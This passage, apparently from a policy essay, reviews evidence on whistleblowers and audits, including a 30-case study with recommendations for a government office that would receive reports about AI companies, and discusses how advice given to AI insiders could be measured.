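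A researcher who counted public cases would find seven, and would credit employees with five (71%) and auditors with two (29%). Yet the auditors would have prevented or stopped 82 of the 100 possible frauds. Such a count can also understate the effect of employees, since some managers behave honestly because they fear their own staff, and no study of detected fraud would include those cases.

The same caution applies to well-known failures such as Theranos. Insiders play a large part in that story, but a laboratory that corrected its tests after a routine inspection would not have become famous.

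### Thirty whistleblowers

Studies of whistleblowers' motives have a similar problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers in the United States. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record 58 pieces of information, such as the person's job, how they reported and what happened to them.

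| What affected the decision to report | Clearly present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motives | 26 of 30 | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 | 9 |
| The prospect of money | 8 | 0 |
| A wish for protection or anonymity | 8 | 3 |
| Discouragement: fear of retaliation | 13 | 12 |
| Discouragement: doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 13 |

People have a reason to describe their own motives as moral, so the researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though all could have received a share of the money recovered.

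This is consistent with the evidence from healthcare fraud. Someone may want to report for moral reasons but be unable to afford to lose their job, and a reward makes that loss easier to bear. The 30 cases are also weak evidence about rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mainly because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous enough to appear on such lists. Among employees who exposed corporate fraud, a far higher share were unnamed, which supports this view. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share who seek anonymity could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

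At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of at least 13. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 25 had gone outside it by their final report. Since the lists include only people whose reports had some effect, the sample is weak evidence about those who complained once and gave up.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. The main ones are that it should

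- pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, possibly more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays,
- accept anonymous reports and protect them against hackers,
- have enough staff to sort the reports, and
- advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

They also want to ban retaliation and to give witness protection to people threatened with violence, as four of the 30 were. But they warn that introducing very large rewards all at once could make AI companies resist other rules, including audits.

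The SEC's experience supports the recommendation about staff. It received about 24,980 reports in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sort the reports. Each person would then have to handle about 500 to 830 reports a year, or roughly two to four every working day.

The proposed advice service would do some of the same work as Third Opinion, and its staff could presumably hear confidential details that an outside expert cannot. However, the service would be part of the office that receives the reports, so some insiders might hesitate to describe a doubt to officials who could open a case, as pilots hesitated to report to the FAA.

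The case for such a service is based more on argument than on data. Beri and Baker do not count how often advice helped or would have helped, and their sample is badly suited to finding out, because at least 27 of the 30 people in it already understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing before they reported it. People who saw something odd, could not tell whether it mattered and said nothing would not have appeared on the lists.

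### Why disasters are harder to count

Pollution and injuries are common enough to measure, but a lottery covering more than 13,000 workplaces still fell just short of a statistically significant result. Catastrophes caused by AI would be far harder to study, because there are few frontier developers and hopefully there will be very few catastrophes.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and good audits would cut this to 0.5%. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be 37% without audits and 61% with them. Such a decade would be only weak evidence that audits work, even though they halve the annual risk in this example, because it would be only about 1.7 times as likely with audits as without.

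Researchers could measure smaller things instead, such as how often a company's published test results match those of a second team, or how quickly it fixes known flaws. This worked well in the Gujarat audits, where the engineers' repeat readings revealed how often auditors gave false figures. But the audits also show the risk of measuring only these things. False reporting fell by about 80%, but far more plants had honest reports than had legal levels of pollution. An AI company could likewise publish accurate test results for a dangerous model.

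### How one could test the experts

None of these studies measured what happens when an insider informally asks an independent expert for advice. Researchers could answer part of that question fairly cheaply, because they could test the experts without involving any insiders.

They could collect past cases in which it is now clear whether a practice was acceptable, remove the identifying details and ask experts which ones sound serious. If experts called 40 of 50 unacceptable practices and 10 of 50 acceptable ones serious, these rates would match the 80% and 20% in the earlier example of an insider's question. With only 50 cases of each kind, the true rate behind the 80% could still be anywhere between about 66% and 90%.

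Researchers could also write a detailed and a vague version of each case and give them to different experts. The difference in the experts' accuracy would show how much accuracy an insider loses by hiding details, which would help anyone deciding how much to reveal.

The test would have some of the same weaknesses as the fraud data. Researchers would have to use cases that came to light, and these may be easier to judge than those that stayed hidden. Experts might recognise a famous case despite the missing details. For many practices in frontier AI, there is also no agreed answer to check the experts' opinions against.

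Measuring how the advice affects insiders would be harder. AIWI could ask them how worried they were before and after an answer, and what they planned to do, without learning who they were. This would show whether experts change insiders' minds, but someone would later have to establish what had happened at the company to show whether the change was in the right direction.
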